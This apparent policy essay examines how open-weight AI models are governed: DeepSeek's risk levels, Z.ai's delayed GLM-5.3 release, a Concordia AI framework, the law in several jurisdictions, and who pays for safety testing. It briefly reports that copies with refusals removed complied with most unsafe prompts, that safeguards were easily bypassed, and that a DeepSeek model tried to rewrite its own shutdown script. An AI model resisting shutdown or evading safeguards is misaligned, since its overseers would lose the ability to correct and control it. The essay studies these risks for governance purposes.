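Strong refusals in an original model don't reliably survive in altered copies. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to five original models and 20 altered ones. The originals complied 19.2% of the time on average, and the altered models 80.0%. Llama refused most of the prompts before alteration, and its altered versions were among the least compliant, which would fit the idea that good training leaves some resistance. But the original Qwen models refused even more, and some of their altered versions were among the most compliant. A weakly trained DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the prompts as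 released, yet its altered version was in the less compliant half of the altered models. With so few models, differences in how they were altered could easily explain these results.

According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, removing refusals from frontier-scale models is uncertain and often makes them perform worse. The damage was slight in Sokhansanj's much smaller models, where about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the originals.

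A careful developer can do more about altered copies by limiting what the model can do before release. Kimi K3.1 may be an early test of this, since someone already offers an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face. Running that copy and an altered Kimi K3 on the same hacking tasks would be an inexpensive way to find out whether Moonshot's reduction in hacking ability persists in the altered copy.

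## Who should decide on a release, and who should pay for the testing

Developers of open-weight models have nearly always decided for themselves whether to publish. In the second half of 2026, some Chinese developers began to set rules for that decision or to withhold something. Their rules address downloadable weights more directly than EU, US or Chinese law does.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its new policy. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself on its own. DeepSeek rates a model separately for each kind of risk, because a model with unremarkable average scores can still be dangerous in one area.

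Each rating depends on two comparisons. Let $s$ be the new model's ability in a field, $o$ the ability of the strongest model anyone can download, and $c$ the ability of the leading closed models. Then

$$\text{level} = \begin{cases} \text{L1} & \text{if } s < o \\ \text{L2} & \text{if } o \le s < c \\ \text{L3} & \text{if } s \ge c \end{cases}$$

| Level | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
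|---|---|
| L1 | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | An analysis against its red lines (outcomes it considers unacceptable), measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | A red-line analysis, committee approval, and a written record of a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

DeepSeek will also test every model it considers releasing for download in all four fields with the service's filters off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In a test by Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Anyone who had tested only the hosted service would therefore have underestimated how often a downloaded copy does this.

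If DeepSeek can't show the margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. It can still offer the model on its website and through its API if the model passes the separate review for those services. DeepSeek therefore needn't lose income by keeping the weights private, and could even earn more, since customers who can't download the model have to pay DeepSeek to use it. That makes the promise easier to keep, but it also means DeepSeek could one day cite safety as the reason for a decision it made for money.

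DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that outside experts may join when necessary. The people who evaluate a model work separately from those who manage its release. In future model cards, DeepSeek will list the risks it evaluated and explain why it published the model.

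These are improvements for a company whose V3.2 system card didn't mention safety evaluations. But DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin, and its red lines are based on expert judgement instead of numbers. Readers of a future model card may learn that DeepSeek thought the margin was sufficient without learning how big it was. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether AI companies will stick to their own rules when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. The policy doesn't name any model that DeepSeek will hold back, so nobody has yet seen it applied to a difficult case.

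### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the weights would follow in two weeks. The model's hacking ability had grown faster during training than the company expected, and the company wanted time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled settings first. Broader access and the API came next, then the weights.

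eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who said that as far as he knew no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia has since published a framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer, but nobody seems to have found an earlier example.

Outsiders could check very little of what happened in those two weeks. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card gives scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety evaluation. It also leaves out what the partners tried and whether Z.ai changed the model in response to their findings. Once the weights were public, anyone could rerun the hacking benchmarks or attack the safeguards, and Anthropic's staff got past the safeguards easily.

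Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start, which makes the delay look more like a schedule than a test the model could fail. Z.ai might have waited longer if a partner had found something alarming, but it is unclear how serious the finding would have had to be. A staged release is a safeguard only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next.

Two weeks is also short for a thorough outside test. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model came out. At that pace, an assessment of GLM-5.3 started on the day of the announcement would have ended about a week after the weights became public. By early September, Hugging Face had counted about 410,000 downloads and listed 37 compressed versions, so a late finding could have warned people but not stopped the model from spreading.

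OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict access to models with comparable abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai had vetted its partners too, but once it published the weights, people could use the model without being vetted. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it couldn't control what people did with the model after that.

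Other Chinese companies have reduced their models' offensive hacking skills. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Alibaba and Tencent did this with advanced models they released, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unlike a delay or a committee's approval, this reduction carries over to downloaded copies, at least until someone trains the skills back in.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

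In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai set out how a developer could make this kind of decision more systematically. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four factors:

- Deployment environment: where and how people will run the model. With open weights, this could be a hospital, a bank or a criminal's own machine, with no monitoring at all.
- Threat source: who might misuse it. The range runs from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, to organisations with as much money and computing as a developer.
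- Enabling capability: what a well-resourced team could get out of the model by training it further, which may be much more than it can do as released.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm, for example by fixing software quickly or screening orders for DNA.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that danger society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable to publish in one year but not in another. Tse and colleagues also want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's host can use its own controls to reduce some of the risk.

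The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's refusals, and the developer publishes the weights with documentation and a way to report problems. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or restricts access, for example to vetted researchers. A model that crosses a red line goes in the red zone, and the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

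How much testing a model needs depends on how its capabilities compare with those of the leading closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. A model that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them needs only simplified tests, with the industry and the open-model community largely governing themselves.

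Tse and colleagues also recommend new tests whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. This is one of their most useful recommendations, because tests of GLM-5.2 would not have shown how much better GLM-5.3 was at hacking.

The framework's main weakness is that it combines the four factors in one overall judgement, with no separate test for each. Two careful people could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. DeepSeek's levels are simpler to apply, but they take less account of how well society could cope with a release.

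### Three developers under these rules

The table compares the two sets of rules using three imaginary developers. Neither set binds any of these developers, so the results assume they follow each set voluntarily.

| Developer | DeepSeek's levels | Concordia AI and Z.ai framework |
|---|---|---|
| A university whose model is far behind | L1: publish after a standard assessment | Probably green: simplified tests, then publish |
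| A start-up that matches the best open model | L2: red-line analysis, mitigation, committee approval | Unclear, perhaps yellow |
| A company that matches the best closed model | L3: publish only with a documented margin | Standardised tests, then yellow or red if the risk is high enough |

The university's decision is easy as long as it knows how its model compares with other open models in each field. Most general models from universities, such as Apertus, are well behind. But a biology department could train a specialised model that is useless at hacking or persuasion and still better than any other open model at designing proteins. DeepSeek's separate ratings for each field would show this, but only if somebody runs at least a cheap test in every field.

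The start-up has a harder time. Its model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already download, so the signatories of the July letter would probably want it published. DeepSeek's rule is stricter, because it puts a new model at L2 even if it only equals the best open one. A start-up with a dozen employees could hardly fill a seven-person committee and keep its evaluators separate from the people managing the release, so someone would have to pay for outside reviewers.

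It isn't clear which duties the start-up has under the framework. Tse and colleagues describe models that exceed, match or fall well below the closed frontier. In hacking, the best open models have recently trailed that frontier by several months, which is neither a match nor obviously "well below". The start-up and a critic could therefore cite the same passage, one to argue for the lighter duties and the other for the heavier ones.

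The start-up's duties can also change without any change to its model. Suppose its model scores 40% on ExploitBench and DeepSeek's levels depend on that benchmark alone. In mid-August 2026, the best downloadable model scored about 32%, so the start-up's model would have been L2. Two weeks later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scores 54%, so the start-up's model would have been L1. This makes sense if only added risk matters, but it also rewards the start-up for waiting until a less cautious developer publishes.

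For the company at the frontier, the choice of test can change how its model is classified. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, where the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison scored 78.0%, so that test would make it L2. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and the best closed model 83.8%, so that test would make it L3. The 0.7-point gap on CyberGym is well within the 95% margin of error, which is about 2.6 points with one run each on 1,507 tasks.

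CyberGym scores can also put a model in two levels at once. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a new model that scored 84.0% would have been L1 because it was weaker than the best open model, and L3 because it was stronger than the best closed model in that comparison. DeepSeek's experts would presumably use several tests and choose a sensible level, but a company that wants to publish its model has some freedom to choose the tests and decide which closed models count. If it includes closed models that only selected organisations can use, a model needs a higher score to reach L3, so fewer models reach it.

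The red lines are meant to be the fixed part of the policy, but DeepSeek requires an analysis against them only at L2 and above. As the best open model improves, L1 will include increasingly dangerous models that nobody has compared with a red line. A fixed threshold for the analysis would solve this.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

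They lose that exemption if their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes such a risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and protect their systems against intruders. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

Most small developers are far below that threshold. Using the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes

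$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, or about 7% of the threshold. But much stronger models can stay below it too. Many large open models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count here. One that uses 40 billion at a time and trains on 25 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations for pretraining, however many parameters it has in total. The European Commission can also designate a model because of what it can do, which will matter more as training becomes more efficient.

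The Act also covers some people who modify models. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original model. Someone who removes a model's refusals in ten minutes uses far less than that, so the rule mostly applies to companies that do a lot of further training.

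The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 order provides for a voluntary safety review, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models. A small open-weight developer therefore has no federal duty to get a review, and may not be able to get one if it wants to. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is binding, but it covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about a fifth of that.

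China's binding rules mostly apply to online services for the public inside the country. A small team that runs a chatbot may have to register it and pass the content tests, while one that only uploads weights to a foreign hub seems to have no comparable duty. The boundary isn't very clear. The rules cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a definition that one paper calls vague, according to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news. The paper also questions how much the exemptions help small open-source teams.

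China's guidance covers open models more directly. A national standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. According to Actualno, the third version of its framework, from September 2026, was the first to include a warning that the most powerful models could bypass their safeguards and resist shutdown.

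The Chinese government may yet go further. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that when Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in July, his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them, although many people took Xi's call as approval for open releases whatever the risk.

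| Place | Small team with a modest open model | Small team with an open model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Evaluation, adversarial tests, incident reports and cybersecurity, if the model counts as a systemic risk |
| US (federal) | No duty under the June order | No duty under the June order |
| China | Registration, if it runs a public service that the rules cover | The same, plus guidance on warning users and prohibiting uses |

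None of this demands much of a team with a modest model. A small team with a dangerous model has few duties outside the EU, and might avoid the EU's heavier duties if it trained the model with little enough compute.

### Government testing

Governments could test the most capable open models at public expense. They already employ specialists in hacking and weapons, so small developers wouldn't have to find and pay their own. Government testers can also use classified information, which a start-up can't buy, to judge what would help an attacker.

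The main objection is that a government may be too slow or have too few testers. The nine Chinese companies in SemiAnalysis's count released about 150 models a year. A team that spent three weeks on each model could assess about 17 a year, so keeping up with those companies alone would take nine teams. A government could avoid most of this work by fully testing only the models that do well on a short screening test. It would also need a deadline, because a start-up may run out of money while waiting three months for a free test.

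Trust is also a problem. Chinese and American developers are unlikely to give unpublished weights to each other's governments. Governments may also be tempted to keep a newly discovered hacking ability for themselves.

### Shared test suites

Building a good test costs far more than running it. If a test costs $F$ to build and $v$ to run on one model, each of $n$ developers that share it pays

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

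Suppose 20 developers split the cost of building a set of tests, and each ran the tests once for $5,000. If the tests cost $200,000 to build, the minimum figure for WMDP, each developer would pay $15,000 in total, compared with $205,000 if it built its own. If a public grant covered the building cost, each developer would pay $5,000.

Paperwork is even easier to share. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. METR gave up its copyright on the framework, so a small company can copy the text and fill in the gaps. This could save a lot of lawyers' time, but the company still has to run the tests it promises.

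A test that is shared publicly soon loses its value because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A detailed public test for weapons knowledge might also help an attacker. One body could keep the questions private and run the test for all developers, but they would then have to trust its grading.

### Paying outside testers

Independent specialists can find problems that a developer missed or would rather ignore. They can also work faster than a government agency if somebody pays them. Li Xiaojian, the head of Fangcun AI, expects independent evaluation to become more important as more companies enter the market, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Li has an interest in saying so because Fangcun does such evaluations, but the argument seems right.

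One objection to having developers pay for testing is that testers who depend on them for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. Fangcun avoided this conflict by testing DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without DeepSeek's support, but The Straits Times reports that Fangcun used only the public API, so its results describe the hosted service. Testers who want to know what a downloaded copy can do need the weights, preferably before the public gets them.

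A common fund could solve part of this. Developers would pay into it, and its managers would choose the testers and pay them regardless of what they found. Companies with large revenues could pay most of the money, while universities and non-profit groups paid little or nothing. Large companies would rightly object that they were paying to test their competitors' models, but they would also benefit, since a disaster caused by one open model could lead governments to restrict all of them.

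### Duties on hubs and hosts

Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift from developers to model hubs and hosting companies, which are closer to users after a release. A hub could, for example, limit a dangerous model to approved users.

Hosts could also help pay for testing. In the week after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, people used it to process about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone, according to a Fangcun figure in The Straits Times. A charge of one cent per million tokens would have raised about $336,000 that week, more than the minimum cost of creating the WMDP tests. The model's users would have paid it, so a non-profit developer that gives its work away would pay nothing.

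These duties miss anyone who runs a model privately, and a list of approved users is fragile. If each of $n$ users independently has a probability $q$ of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Restricted downloads may work for a few dozen research groups, but they won't work for long with thousands of customers, because any one customer could leak the weights. If each of 1,000 approved users independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Identity checks would also put off some legitimate researchers, and small hubs might struggle to pay for them.

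### Licence terms

A developer can prohibit harmful uses in its licence, which costs almost nothing. The prohibition gives the developer grounds to act against a company that openly breaks the terms, and shows honest users what the developer considers unacceptable. DeepSeek and Z.ai mostly do without such terms because they use the permissive MIT licence.

Licence terms offer almost no protection against deliberate misuse, because criminals will ignore them. Even honest users may never see the original terms if they are using a modified copy.

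A model's users are more promising as a source of money for testing than as decision-makers on its release. A licence could be free for most people but require large companies to contribute to testing if they make money from the model. The objection is that many businesses would instead choose a model under the MIT licence, which allows free commercial use. The developer would probably also lose its exemption from some EU documentation requirements, which is meant for models that anyone can use freely. A small team might then spend part of what it earned on the extra documentation.

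### Rules that stop at a border

Model files can move between countries in minutes, which complicates all of these arrangements. A developer in China can publish a model on an American hub, and someone in Europe can compress it and upload it again. The EU can apply its rules to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, but it would have trouble collecting a fine from a few volunteers abroad.

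Strict rules in one country could also put most of the burden on its small developers. If a French start-up has to pay for expert tests and a rival elsewhere doesn't, the start-up might move, stop publishing weights or close. People in France could still download the rival's model. That is a good reason for a government to pay for the tests it requires, at least for small developers.

The case for national rules is stronger for the few companies at the frontier. They have offices, investors and large customers, so governments can enforce rules against them, and nobody can download an equivalent model if every company able to build one withholds it. Getting them all to do so requires cooperation, above all between the US and China. If only one of the two acted, it would gain some time, which recent estimates of the lag in hacking ability suggest would be months.

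Governments can test models from each other's countries without a treaty. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 after Moonshot had launched the model but before it released the weights. If developers had to offer a strong model as a hosted service for a month before publishing its weights, testers in every country would have the same opportunity. They would still need the developer's help to test the model without its filters or train it for dangerous tasks. The delay would be hardest on small companies with no servers of their own, but a public computing centre could host their models for the month.
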